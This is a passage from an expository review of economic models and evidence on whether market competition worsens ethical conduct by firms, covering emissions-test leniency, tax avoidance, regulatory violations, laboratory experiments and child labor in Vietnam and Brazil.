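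As competition becomes very intense among firms whose customers gain from misconduct, every firm's conduct approaches that of the firm with the least scrupulous owner. Dewatripont and Tirole call this a race to the supplier ethical bottom. If the least scrupulous owner has no scruples, the other owners' scruples stop mattering. But the consciences of workers and investors still affect conduct. Workers who accept lower wages from a decent employer reduce the cost of decent conduct for any firm that practices it, so competition gives firms no reason to abandon it.

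Competition worsens conduct only if some owners have fewer scruples than others. If the two doctors who set their own fees both value honesty at $25 a patient, competition can drive their fees down to cost and both will remain honest. A third doctor with no scruples could charge the same fee and include a fake note worth $10 to the patient. To match that offer, the honest doctors would have to charge $10 less than their costs.

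A nonprofit organization is in a similar position from the start, because it plans to break even. In the model, nonprofits behave as well as possible when they compete only with each other, but if competition is intense, one profit-seeking entrant is enough to bring them all down to its own standard. As evidence, Dewatripont and Tirole cite Arnould, Bertrand and Hallock (2005), who found that American nonprofit hospitals tied managers' pay and job security more closely to financial results where they faced more competition from profit-seeking hospitals. This is only indirect evidence about how the hospitals treated patients. Dewatripont and Tirole would rather shelter nonprofits from profit-seeking rivals than weaken competition in general.

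A scrupulous firm can sometimes do well before it reaches that point. An owner who cares about the total harm her industry does has an extra reason to cut her price, because each customer she wins comes from a worse firm. Dewatripont and Tirole show that when a few such owners face many unscrupulous ones, and can still cover their costs, each sells more than an unscrupulous rival does.

### Where the model parts from Shleifer

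Shleifer argues that competition lowers owners' incomes and so reduces what they will pay for ethical conduct. Dewatripont and Tirole do not discuss his article, but their conclusion differs because they assume that an owner values an extra dollar of profit equally whether she is rich or poor. A fall in her income therefore does not change what she will pay for ethical conduct. If she would give up $20,000 for the sake of her conscience when she could earn $30,000, she would also give it up when she could earn $22,000.

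It would be easy to add an income effect. In the example with 2√*a*, the owner spends *α*² dollars a unit on ethics. If her *α* fell from 0.5 to 0.25 as competition made her poorer, her spending would fall from 25 cents to about 6 cents a unit. Competition would then worsen conduct even with flexible prices and a healthy markup. So the irrelevance result doesn't refute Shleifer, but it shows that, at least for firms that are still making money, his argument needs the assumption that ethical conduct is a normal good.

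Both accounts still include the exit channel. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, it comes from the break-even constraint. The worse practice spreads whether scrupulous firms lower their standards to stay in business, as they do in the model, or refuse and have to close.

Dewatripont and Tirole focus on how firms reward the people who run them. A manager who receives only part of the profit gives up less money by behaving well, so she acts as if her conscience were stronger. In the same example, raising a manager's share of the profit from 10% to 20% would cut spending on ethics by three quarters. They cite a study by Gupta and colleagues (2021), which found that private equity ownership of American nursing homes raised the short-term death rate of Medicare patients by 10%. Private equity firms usually offer strong profit incentives, but the new owners also cut nursing staff and added interest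 and fees to the homes' costs, so incentives may be only part of the explanation.

### Fines, niches and emotional dilemmas

Thanassoulis's model is about finance, where a client often can't see misconduct until long after paying. Firms first announce their prices. Each owner then decides privately how much to take from clients by dishonest means, such as selling them insurance they don't need. The more she takes, the more likely a regulator is to catch her. If it does, she loses a share of her profit.

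Suppose an honest financial adviser would earn a markup of *m* dollars per client. If she takes another *y* dollars from each, her chance of conviction rises by one percentage point for every dollar, and a conviction costs her all her profit. Her conscience bothers her as much as losing 50 cents for each dollar she takes. Per client, she ends up with:

(*m* + *y*)(1 − 0.01*y*) − 0.5*y*

This is highest when *y* = 25 − *m*/2. She takes $5 from each client when her markup is $40 and $15 when it is $20. She would take nothing if she could charge a markup of $50.

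The adviser's conduct does not depend on how many clients she has. If a new firm took half her clients without changing prices, she would behave as before, since her dishonest gains, her moral discomfort and her expected fine would all halve. So far the model's result matches Dewatripont and Tirole's. Competition affects conduct through the fine, because an adviser with a thin markup has little honest profit to lose. Without the fine, the markup would not matter, but this adviser would have no reason to limit what she takes.

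New competitors therefore increase misconduct in mass markets, where markups shrink, but reduce it in niche markets, where firms respond by raising prices and markups grow. Thanassoulis suggests identifying niche markets by how a firm responds when its costs alone rise. In a niche market, the firm raises its price by more than the increase in cost. He cites research on a large Chicago supermarket chain that found this response for 14% of products. If other markets are similar, only a minority are niche markets.

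Customers in a mass market may be worse off even though they pay less. When the adviser's markup fell from $40 to $20, each client saved $20, but the adviser took another $10 from each through misconduct. If every dollar she takes does $3 of harm, that extra misconduct does $30 of harm and leaves the client $10 worse off overall, unless the wider choice of advisers makes up for it. Clients who expect to be cheated can prevent this, because they treat a low price as a warning. In the model, misconduct disappears if all clients do this and each dollar taken does at least $2 of harm.

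*The I.O. of ethics and cheating*, an earlier discussion paper by Thanassoulis, gives broadly applicable conditions under which more competition leads to more malpractice. In the 2023 model, more competition has the same effect in mass markets, but only when the moral dilemma is of the kind that people reason about.

Thanassoulis takes the distinction from psychology. Brain-imaging research by Joshua Greene and colleagues suggests that people weigh the consequences when a moral dilemma feels impersonal, but react quickly and emotionally, as if obeying a rule, when it feels personal. Thanassoulis represents the emotional reaction as a fixed moral cost, which an owner bears in full as soon as she does anything wrong, however many clients she cheats. She may still cheat them if she stands to make enough money.

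Suppose the adviser's fixed moral cost is equivalent to $5,000, and she has no further qualms once she has overcome it. With a markup of $20, misconduct would gain her at most $16 per client after allowing for the fine. If she has 1,000 clients, she could gain up to $16,000, so she engages in misconduct. If she has 100 clients, she could gain at most $1,600, so she stays honest. With 100 clients, she would stay honest even if competition reduced her markup to zero, since she could then gain at most $2,500.

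A market of many small firms can therefore stay clean because none of them is big enough to make misconduct worth the distress. Thanassoulis's predictions for the four combinations are:

| Market and dilemma | Few firms | Many small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Mass market, reasoned | Clean | Misconduct |
| Niche market, reasoned | Misconduct | Clean |
| Mass market, emotional | Clean | Clean |
| Niche market, emotional | Misconduct | Clean |

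With a moderate number of firms, an emotional dilemma can produce either outcome, and two otherwise identical markets could end up with different habits.

Only one of the four combinations produces misconduct among many small firms, but it may be a common one. British firms sold mortgage customers payment protection insurance that many of them didn't need, a scandal that cost the industry tens of billions of pounds. In 2008, 6,619 firms were active in that market. Thanassoulis treats this kind of selling as a reasoned dilemma, because its moral status is open to doubt, and money laundering as an emotional one, because of its links to organized crime. He presents both classifications as conjectures. Until someone measures how people in finance react to each practice, researchers may be tempted to classify a practice as emotional because small firms avoid it.

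If the distinction is right, training can change which kind of dilemma people face. Professional bodies teach simple rules, such as putting the client first, and test them in exams. Thanassoulis expects this to turn a reasoned dilemma into something closer to an emotional one. He recommends such training where many small firms compete in a mass market, as financial advisers and mortgage sellers do. It could backfire in a mass market with only a few firms. Someone who weighs the harm to each client has a reason to hold back at every step, but in his model someone who has broken a rule has no further moral reason to hold back, so only the fine restrains her.

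## What happens to conduct when competition increases

The models predict different effects of competition in different markets, and only evidence from real firms can show which effect is common. This evidence is hard to collect because firms hide their violations. A researcher can count the violations that officials discover, but that number depends on both how firms behave and how well officials look. Suppose 10 of the 100 firms in one industry break a rule and inspectors catch half of them, while in another industry 40 of the 100 firms break it and inspectors catch a tenth of them. The official record would show five offenders in the first industry and four in the second, even though four times as many firms broke the rule in the second.

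Researchers can also look for patterns that honest conduct would not produce. Pierce and Snyder examined vehicle emissions tests in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*. The number of results dropped abruptly at the legal limit, and when the state tightened its standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Owners could hardly have repaired so many cars at once, so inspectors were probably manipulating the tests. Studies of such patterns mostly find more misconduct where competition is stronger, but a large study of official records finds less.

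### Inspectors who pass dirty cars

New York State leaves emissions testing to licensed private businesses, such as repair shops, gas stations and car dealers. The driver wants the car to pass, and other people breathe the exhaust if it passes when it shouldn't. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed about 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. The state set the fee at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete on price. A loyal customer was worth far more than the fee, since servicing and repairs for a single car could cost over $2,000 a year. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year.

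Bennett and colleagues found that each additional garage within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) was associated with a rise of 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate, after adjusting for neighborhood and for each car's model, age and mileage. Since 93% of cars passed anyway, this means that roughly one in a hundred of the cars that would have failed passed because of the extra rival.

Pass rates may be higher where garages cluster because the cars there are in better condition, rather than because garages cheat. The sample included 442 facilities that tested only their owners' fleets, such as police cars or a utility's vans. These facilities had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Competition also made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

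An inspector can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in the car's computer, but this also resets several "readiness indicators", which are set again only after a good deal of driving. Cars from model year 2000 or earlier could take the test with two indicators unset, and newer cars with only one, so erasing codes worked better on the older cars. An extra rival raised the older cars' pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer cars' rate. This suggests that competition encouraged inspectors to erase codes, but it isn't decisive, because older cars also fail more often, which gives inspectors more occasions to cheat.

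Garages in their first year of testing responded to each rival about four times as strongly as established ones. With no rivals nearby, they were stricter than established garages. Bennett and colleagues point out that newcomers were desperate for customers but could not attract them with low introductory prices, as a new business normally would, because New York did not allow it. Of the newcomers, 40% stopped testing within a year and another 34% in the second year.

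A single rival has a much larger effect where there was none before. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied Chile, where many towns have only one vehicle inspection firm and the government decides when another may enter. Between 2015 and 2024, the government added competitors in 13 local markets. They compared the same vehicle's results at the same station before and after a rival arrived, using over 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old. The chance of passing the whole inspection rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The chance of passing the emissions test alone rose from 90% to about 95%, cutting failures by about half.

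Most of the change came in going from one firm to two, and further rivals added little. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where most garages already had plenty of competition. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, a city with many stations, they found almost no effect.

The estimates come from only thirteen markets, and they become smaller and noisier without an adjustment for each station's own long-term trend. The effect on air quality is even less certain. Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20% after a rival entered, which is a large increase given that only one more old car in twenty passed, and after two years it was no longer statistically clear. Road accidents did not increase, although the stations also became more lenient about safety. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers learn about bad brakes even when the car passes,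 and then repair them or drive more carefully. Few drivers have the same reason to worry about their exhaust.

The Chilean stations began passing more cars about six months before the new rival opened. They had not yet lost any customers to it, so lost income cannot explain the early rise. Station closures cannot explain it either, because the comparison follows stations that stayed open. Barahona and colleagues think the stations were building a reputation for easy passes. Two stations in a town share a fixed number of customers, so if both are lenient, they gain nothing as a pair and each risks losing its license, a problem the Staffordshire potters also described.

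A false inspection pass attracts customers, whereas child labor lowers costs, so false passes are not strictly a cost-saving practice. However, a careless inspection may also save some money. Inspections in Chile became 26% shorter when a rival entered the market, which could mean either better service or less care.

Bennett and colleagues cite similar behavior in other trades where the customer wants a particular verdict. In a 2011 study, Becker and Milbourn found that bond ratings, which the companies issuing the bonds pay for, rose when a third rating agency entered the market. In a 2010 study, Snyder found that American liver-transplant centers facing competition admitted patients to intensive care to exaggerate how sick they were and move them up the waiting list. Because rival centers did the same, patients ended up about where they would have been on the list if every center had been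 honest.

### Profits that firms do not report

Tax avoidance is closer to the practices Shleifer had in mind because, like corruption "with theft", it lowers a firm's costs at the treasury's expense. *Competition and Corporate Tax Avoidance* (Cai and Liu, 2009) found that Chinese industrial firms in more competitive environments avoided more tax.

An earlier working paper, Cai, Liu and Xiao's *Does Competition Encourage Unethical Behavior?*, sets out the method, using data on more than 20,000 large and medium-sized firms from 1995 to 2002. Outsiders can't observe a firm's true profit, but they can roughly estimate it by subtracting the firm's reported spending on materials and other inputs from its reported output. This estimate and the profit a firm reports follow different accounting rules, so they can differ even when the firm is honest. For example, goods made this year may be sold next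 year. Cai and colleagues therefore measured how closely the two figures moved together. If the estimate rises by 100 yuan, an honest firm's reported profit should rise by a similar amount in any industry. If reported profit typically rises by 60 yuan in one industry and by 50 in a more competitive one, firms in the more competitive industry are probably hiding more.

They found that a firm in an industry one standard deviation more competitive than average reported up to 18% less profit than an otherwise identical firm in an average industry. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.) The pattern held whether they measured competition by the number of firms, how much a few firms dominated the industry, or average profit margins.

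The calculation assumes that competition does not affect how the two profit figures would relate if firms reported honestly. If firms in competitive industries also tend to hold more unsold goods, they could look dishonest when they are not. Cai and colleagues tested the assumption at length, and Cai and Liu added tests based on policy changes from outside the industries, but these tests cannot replace examining the firms' true accounts. Some of the hidden profit also escaped tax through legal loopholes, which many people would condemn less than fraud.

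Cai and colleagues explain their finding with a model in which firms invest the money they keep from the tax office. A firm that invests less than its rivals loses more customers when the market is more competitive, so competition gives every firm more reason to hide profit, however scrupulous or rich its owner is. The model also predicts that firms will hide more when they face higher taxes or find it hard to borrow, and the data matched both predictions. The finding therefore supports Shleifer's prediction, but not necessarily his explanation that poorer owners are less willing to give up money to be honest.

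American firms show a similar pattern. In *Foreign Competition and Tax Avoidance* (2020), a one-standard-deviation increase in import competition was associated with a 9% fall in firms' effective tax rates, the share of profit they pay in tax. The link was strongest among firms that were short of finance. But tax avoidance may not keep rising with competition. In the model in *Two Faces of Product Market Competition and Tax Avoidance* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2021), it rises at first and then falls, because competition gives managers more reason to avoid tax, for fear of being punished for poor results, but also makes the saving less valuable to shareholders.

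Surveys of bribery give conflicting results. Earlier comparisons of countries linked stronger competition with less corruption, but Alexeev and Song found more corruption among individual firms that faced stronger competition. They distrust the country comparisons partly because corrupt officials can restrict competition to create profits they can share in.

### Violations on the official record

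The most detailed evidence against the theory comes from companies listed on American stock exchanges. In *Do product market threats discipline corporate misconduct?*, Chen, Su and colleagues combined data on 8,427 firms with federal records of their violations from 2000 to 2018, for a total of 64,173 firm-years (one firm in one year). The violations included pollution, fraud and, most commonly, unsafe workplaces.

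The main measure of competition comes from the product descriptions that listed firms must publish every year. It compares the words a firm uses with the words its rivals are adding or dropping. A high score means that rivals' products are becoming more like the firm's. The score measures the threat from rivals, which differs somewhat from how easily customers switch when a price goes up.

Firms had at least one recorded violation in 17% of firm-years when competitive threat was in the lowest third, and in 7.4% when it was in the highest third. Part of this gap reflects differences between industries, since chemical companies have far more violations than makers of computers and other business equipment. But the pattern remained when Chen and colleagues adjusted for industry, year, firm size, debt and profitability. A one-standard-deviation increase in threat was associated with penalties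 about 30% lower.

Chen and colleagues also looked at 36 large cuts in American import tariffs, which expose domestic firms to more foreign competition. Over the next three years, penalties at the affected firms fell by about 19% relative to penalties at firms in other industries, a result that is barely significant by the usual statistical standard. They describe their findings as associations and do not claim that competition caused the improvement.

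Chen and colleagues offer an explanation that resembles Samuel Ricard's account of the merchant who protects his reputation. Competition gives people who dislike a firm's conduct somewhere else to go. After a violation, a firm's sales grew more slowly, and the slowdown was greater in competitive markets, even when the violation harmed workers or the environment. Violations against employees were associated with lower productivity and more staff leaving. Investors demanded a higher return, and share prices fell further when the offender faced strong competition. Chen and colleagues also cite Cao and colleagues (2021), who found that firms under intense competition are more likely to publicize each other's wrongdoing.

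The main weakness of this evidence is its reliance on official records. Chen and colleagues count a firm with no recorded violation as having committed none, and their database leaves out penalties under $5,000. The recorded improvement could therefore be smaller or larger than the true one. If rivals in competitive industries expose one another, officials catch a larger share of offenders there, and the true improvement is larger than the recorded one. But if competition has led most firms in an industry to adopt the same improper practice, no firm stands out, so competition would both increase misconduct and help to conceal it. Barahona and colleagues make this point about inspection stations, where a high pass rate stops being a warning sign once every station has one.

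This problem affects some of Chen and colleagues' other results less. Firms under more competitive threat had fewer injuries per hour worked, and people can learn of an injury without an inspector. These firms also faced fewer lawsuits in federal courts, although someone still has to discover the harm before suing.

The sample also differs from the setting that worried Shleifer most, poor countries with weak governments. It consists of large companies, with average assets of $3.4 billion, in a country with many active regulators. If one of these companies responds to competition by buying from a foreign factory that employs children, American enforcement records normally won't show it.

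### Good deeds after tariff cuts

Other researchers have studied corporate social responsibility, which is what firms do for society beyond what the law requires. In *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Flammer (2015) studied 34 large tariff cuts in American manufacturing between 1992 and 2005. She compared 254 affected firms with similar firms in industries whose tariffs had not fallen much. After the cuts, the affected firms increased their good practices, as counted by KLD, a company that rated firms for ethical investors.

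Flammer argues that American firms could not easily match the prices of foreign rivals, so they tried to win the loyalty of people at home. Consistent with this, the increase was larger among firms that sell directly to consumers, and it benefited customers and employees more than the environment or society at large.

The tariff cuts were large in proportion but small in absolute terms. On average the rate fell from 2.6% to 1.3%, which saved an importer $1.30 on a $100 shipment. Firms do seem to have noticed, since many mentioned stronger competition in their annual reports after such cuts. A more serious limitation is that Flammer's index counts only good practices. A firm that opened a day-care center for its employees would score higher even if it also dumped more waste in the river. Flammer left out harmful practices because earlier research had found that subtracting them from the good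 ones does not give a valid measure. Chen and colleagues used the same ratings for 2000 to 2014 but scored good and harmful practices separately. In their data, competition went with fewer harmful practices but had no significant effect on good ones, which Flammer had found to increase.

*Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility*, a working paper by Ding and colleagues, compares 48 countries from 2002 to 2015. Firms increased their social responsibility activities when their country's competition laws became stricter. The effect was about twice as large in countries where social norms gave above-average weight to such conduct as in the whole sample, according to a summary published under the same title by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2020). It was also larger for firms that had held more market power beforehand, as one would expect if the laws worked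 by reducing that power. But governments may strengthen labor and environmental laws in the same years as competition laws, and the effects are hard to separate completely.

Good conduct can help a firm compete only if someone rewards it. *Does Market Competition Dampen Environmental Performance?*, a study of Chinese firms, found that environmental performance was worse where competition was stronger, and concluded that firms there could do little to escape competition by being greener. This result suggests that Flammer's finding does not hold everywhere.

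Competition from imports seems to have made American companies more generous toward customers and employees, as Flammer found, and also led them to pay a smaller share of their profits in tax. A firm can have reason to do both, because customers and employees notice how it treats them but few of them check how much tax it pays.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in the conduct they examine as well as in their results.

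| Conduct | Who bears most of the harm | Do customers gain? | How researchers measured it | Change with more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient emissions tests (Bennett and colleagues; Barahona and colleagues) | People who breathe the exhaust | Yes, their cars pass | Inferred from pass rates | More leniency |
| Hidden profits (Cai and colleagues; Cai and Liu) | The treasury | Perhaps, through lower prices | Inferred from output and costs | More hiding |
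| Violations of federal law (Chen and colleagues) | Workers, customers and neighbors | Seldom directly | Official records | Fewer recorded violations |
| Good practices (Flammer; Ding and colleagues) | Nobody | Often | Ratings and similar data | More good practices |

Competition seems to protect people who can stop dealing with a firm, such as cheated customers and workers in unsafe jobs. The treasury can't switch to another taxpayer, and a child with asthma can't choose which garage the neighbors use. The division isn't perfect, because Chen and colleagues also found fewer environmental violations among firms under more competitive threat. They think some customers and employees leave firms that commit these violations on principle. Investors seem to expect fewer departures over environmental violations, since share prices showed no statistically clear fall after them.

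Leaving a firm also helps only if another firm behaves better. Once all ten shoemakers employ children, a child who quits one workshop finds the same work at the next. Chen and colleagues' explanation therefore works best early in the spread that the theory describes, while few firms have adopted the practice.

Customers have even less reason to punish a firm when they gain from its misconduct. The drivers in New York and Chile knew what they were getting, but buyers can also gain from misconduct they don't know about. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee studied firms that manipulate the measurements a regulation relies on. They found that under strict rules, buyers gain from the manipulation even when they are fooled, because prices are lower. They also found that a regulation roughly triples what a firm can gain by cheating when all its rivals are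 honest. The first firm to evade a rule gets a larger advantage if complying is expensive.

Fixed prices also matter, as Dewatripont and Tirole predicted for markets where customers gain from misconduct. New York's garages could not offer a discount to a driver whose car had failed. Chilean stations could have, because their official price is only a maximum, but according to the transport ministry none has ever charged less. A discount would probably have achieved little, because even a free inspection would save a driver only $12 to $30, much less than the hundreds of dollars that repairs can cost. Flexible prices helped the honest doctor because her markup exceeded what a fake sick note was worth to her patients. Fixed prices are not the whole explanation, however, because Chinese firms that faced more competition hid more profit during years when the government was loosening its control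 over prices.

Researchers who inferred hidden misconduct found more of it under competition, while Chen and colleagues, who counted detected violations, found less. Counts of detected violations can leave out a lot of misconduct. In 2010, New York State carried out nearly 7,000 audits of garages, which together with customers' complaints led it to revoke 66 licenses and suspend 109. Those made up fewer than 2% of the garages in Bennett and colleagues' sample. Yet three earlier studies, in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that inspectors falsely passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. Those estimates mostly concern an older test that was easier to manipulate, but the difference is still very large, and a researcher who saw only the revoked and suspended licenses could easily have concluded that the trade was honest.

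Both sets of results may be correct. Competition can make firms more careful about misconduct that people are likely to discover and resent, and less careful about misconduct that stays hidden or pleases the customer. Child labor could fall into either category. A factory that supplies a famous brand has reason to fear exposure, while a workshop that sells unlabeled shoes at a street market has almost none.

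### Competition in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the problem of hidden misconduct because researchers can see or calculate who cheated. Researchers also randomly choose who has to compete, which avoids the problem that competitive industries differ from others in many ways. However, the wrongdoing in experiments is usually minor and the competition artificial.

The best-known example is a 2013 experiment by the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech, in which participants could give up money to save a mouse's life. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) reports that more participants did so when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. But the experiment compared a market with no market, rather than strong competition with weak competition. A trader who turns down a deal may also expect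 someone else to accept it, so the replacement excuse could explain part of the result. Later experiments with other designs raised doubts about how robust the finding was and what it meant. Bartling, Weber and Yao varied the strength of competition and found no such effect.

Each of these experiments used one design, and another reasonable design might have produced a different result. To measure how much the design matters, Huber and colleagues invited research teams to each propose an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behavior, with one version that included competition and one that didn't. Ninety-five teams submitted designs. The organizers selected 50 at random, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. In January 2022, 18,123 people took part, about 400 per design.

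The designs varied widely. In one, participants had five minutes to solve as many puzzles as they could, and received £0.10 for every correct answer they claimed. In the competitive version, they received another £0.70 if they claimed more than a randomly chosen opponent. The measure of dishonesty was the difference between the claimed and true scores. In another, participants moved sliders on a screen to their midpoints, then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity. In the competitive version, the best of 25 players at the slider task won £10. In a third, the only prizes were symbolic medals, and participants could then raise or lower one another's payments.

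Across all 45 designs, competition worsened behavior by 0.086 standard deviations. If behavior follows a bell curve, this would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. The estimate is statistically significant by the strict standard the organizers chose in advance. Part of the effect may come from four designs in which dropout rates differed between the two versions. Allowing for those designs reduces the estimate to 0.066 standard deviations.

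The differences between designs were larger than the average effect. Seven designs gave at least suggestive evidence that competition worsened behavior, two gave at least suggestive evidence that it improved behavior, and 36 showed no clear effect. Huber and colleagues estimate that a randomly chosen design could produce anything from a harmful effect of 0.48 standard deviations to a beneficial one of 0.31. Even with unlimited participants, this range would shrink only a little. This is a good reason not to rely heavily on the mouse experiment, or on any single experiment that found no effect.

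Before the data came in, the teams rated the quality of one another's designs. The better-rated half showed no clear effect of competition, while the worse-rated half showed suggestive evidence of harm. This difference does not establish that the harm comes from poor experiments, because a small effect is harder to detect with only half of the designs. Across all 45, a design's rating had no clear relationship with its result.

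If Shleifer is right, competition should do most harm where misconduct helps people win. Misconduct helped people win in 26 of the designs, including the one with the puzzles. In the other 19, including the one with the sliders, the moral choice had no effect on who won. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference in results between the two groups, although they warn that they had too few designs to detect a modest one. Most of the designs were also contests for a prize or a rank. A contest for a £0.70 bonus poorly reproduces the difficulty of a shoemaker whose rivals' prices determine his income.

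Laboratory experiments also leave out the slowest part of the theory. In a short online experiment, losers earn a little less than winners, and nobody has to close a business. Over several years, closures and imitation can change a trade even if no owner changes, as Alchian argued. Studying this would require following the same firms long enough to see which ones disappear, and recording how each behaved beforehand. The New York emissions tests came from a trade in which about three-quarters of new garages gave up within two years, so such a change was possible. But a difference in pass rates between areas with more and less competition does not by itself show how many garages changed their habits and how many strict ones had already gone.

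## Whether rising incomes reverse the effect

Shleifer thought that globalization had intensified competition in much of the world, but he did not think this was making unethical conduct more common. He argued that in the long run competition raises growth, growth raises incomes, and richer people demand better conduct and adopt less tribal moral views. Any of these steps could fail while the others hold. An economy can grow while its poorest families earn no more, and people can become richer without caring more about how other people's children are treated.

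Child labor is the best test case, because researchers have followed the same families as they became richer, and international agencies have estimates of the number of working children going back to 2000.

### From competition to higher incomes

Shleifer cites no evidence that competition raises growth, but research on trade, which exposes firms to foreign rivals, provides some. *Does Globalization Increase Child Labor?* (Edmonds and Pavcnik, 2002) cites research by Frankel and Romer that found higher incomes in economies more open to trade. This is only partial support, since trade also brings firms new customers and cheaper machines, which could also raise incomes.

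Shleifer's argument relies on the growth that comes when competition pushes firms to do things such as invent a faster stitching machine. The saving from child labor is not growth of this kind. When all ten shoemakers hired children and the price settled at $19, their customers saved a combined $200,000 a year, but nobody had found a better way to make shoes.

Even when incomes rise, the owners may gain little. If a new machine cuts the cost of a pair of shoes by $5 for every producer, competition passes that saving on to customers too. An owner who refuses to hire children still spends $2 a pair more than her rivals, and the break-even constraint is as strict in a rich country as in a poor one. Unless owners earn economic rent, growth can reverse the effect only through other people, such as customers who will pay more for their shoes, citizens who will pay for inspectors, or parents who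 no longer need their children's wages.

### Why parents send children to work

In *The Economics of Child Labor*, Basu and Van (1998) assume that a family sends its children to work only if its income from other sources is very low. They call this the *luxury axiom*, because it treats a child's free time as something the poorest families can't afford. As evidence, they note that the children of better-off families seldom work even in very poor countries, and they cite Claudia Goldin's study of late nineteenth-century Philadelphia, where children were less likely to work if their fathers earned more. Their other main assumption, the *substitution axiom*, is that adults can do the work that children do.

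Under these assumptions, the same town can settle into either of two situations. Suppose it has 100 families, each with one parent and one child, and a family needs $4 a day to live. A child does half as much work as an adult and earns half as much. If only the parents work, employers must pay them $5 a day to fill their jobs. At that wage, no parent sends a child to work. If the children work as well, labor is more plentiful and the adult wage falls to $3. A parent then can't support the family alone and needs the child's $1.50.

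Either situation can continue indefinitely. Families are worse off when the children work, with $4.50 a day instead of $5, but no family can change this by keeping its own child at home, because one child's absence barely changes the wage. The Staffordshire potters described a similar trap for employers.

Growth can remove the trap, because employers will pay more for the same amount of labor if workers become more productive. The table shows what happens if employers are willing to pay $1.50 a day more, or $1.50 less, than in the example.

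| What employers will pay | Adult wage if only adults work | Adult wage if children work too | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 less | $3.50 | $1.50 | Children work |
| As in the example | $5.00 | $3.00 | Either situation can last |
| $1.50 more | $6.50 | $4.50 | Children stay at home |

Basu and Van suggest that Britain may have passed through all three stages, starting in the early nineteenth century and reaching the last by the start of the twentieth. In the 1851 census, 36.6% of boys and 19.9% of girls aged 10 to 14 in England and Wales were working. They cite research suggesting that child labor was already declining before the factory laws, which would mean that something other than legislation, perhaps higher incomes, started the decline.

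### Vietnam in the 1990s

Between 1993 and 1997, Vietnam's output per person grew by 6% to 7% a year and child labor fell by 28%. In *Does Child Labor Decline with Improving Economic Status?*, Edmonds (2003) tried to estimate how much of the fall higher incomes could explain, since new schools, laws or technology could also have caused it. He used data from 3,347 households with children aged 6 to 15, which were surveyed in about 1993 and again about five years later.

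Edmonds started with the differences between families in 1993. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of children worked among families that spent $90 a person each year, and 20% among families that spent $130. If a family's spending then rose from $90 to $130, the chance that its child worked should have fallen by 10 percentage points. Edmonds made such a prediction at each level of spending and compared it with what had happened by 1998.

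Higher spending accounted for 59% of the decline in child labor. It accounted for 80% among families that rose out of poverty, but for less than half among those already above the poverty line. Among families too poor to buy 2,100 calories a day for each person, which cost about $65 a year, a little more money made no clear difference to child labor. Above that level, child labor fell as spending rose, most steeply around the poverty line of $106 and more slowly from about $192. This is roughly what the luxury axiom predicts if families differ in how much they think they need.

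Because the surveys returned to the same households, unchanging customs or callous parents cannot explain the decline in child labor. But Edmonds does not claim to have shown that income caused it. A child's earnings add to what a family spends, and whatever raises a family's income may also change how useful its children's work is. The pattern among families that started just below the poverty line does support the income explanation. Child labor fell in those whose spending rose and generally increased in the few whose spending fell.

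Edmonds and Pavcnik studied one reason incomes rose. Vietnam had limited rice exports to keep food cheap at home, and it relaxed the limit during the 1990s. Partly because of this change, the price of rice rose by an average of 29% more than other prices. It rose much more in some communities than in others, and a 30% increase went with a fall of about 9 percentage points in the share of children working. Rice prices could account for almost half of the national decline in child labor. This overlaps with Edmonds's 59%, since higher rice prices were one reason farming families became richer.

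Child labor fell most in families that owned land, which had the most to gain from the higher price of rice. It could have increased, because the higher price also made children's work more valuable to farmers. Older girls benefited especially, and more of them went to school.

This is good evidence that access to foreign markets can reduce child labor, but the Vietnamese farmers received a higher price for what they sold, whereas competition forced the shoemakers to accept a lower one. According to *Globalization Reduces Child Labor in Vietnam* (2002), a summary by the American research organization NBER, Edmonds and Pavcnik acknowledge that the effect could differ where cheap imports displace local products and the incomes they provide.

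### When better times put children to work

A local boom can increase child labor. Kruger, Soares and Berthelon (2010), in *Household Choices of Child Labor and Schooling*, studied Brazil's coffee regions between 1993 and 2003. Children worked less and went to school more if their families were wealthier or their parents earned more. But among families of similar wealth and income, a temporary increase in the value of the local coffee crop led to more child labor and less schooling. The result held when they used rainfall and temperature to isolate changes in the crop that did not depend on families' decisions.

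An earlier study, *Coffee production effects on child labor and schooling in rural Brazil* (2006), found that coffee booms led middle-income children to work more and poorer families to take their children out of school, but did not affect richer children. In their published version, Soares, Kruger and Berthelon (2012) also found the strongest effects among children from poor backgrounds.

Economists explain the contrast with two opposing effects. Suppose a child who could earn $1 a day picking coffee can earn $2 this season. The family is a little richer, which makes it easier to keep the child in school (the *income effect*). But each day at school now costs the family $2 in lost wages instead of $1, which is a reason to send the child to work (the *substitution effect*). A short boom hardly changes what a family expects to earn over the years, so the substitution effect is likely to be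 stronger. When a parent's wage rises permanently and the child's doesn't, there is only an income effect.

In Vietnam the income effect was stronger, at least for families with land. The Brazilian results are therefore compatible with Shleifer's prediction about the long run, but they are evidence against the idea that conduct improves whenever business does. Kruger and colleagues also cite research on a Brazilian program that paid families whose children attended school. The program increased attendance but had no significant effect on child labor, perhaps because many children can both work and attend school.

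### The world's 138 million working children

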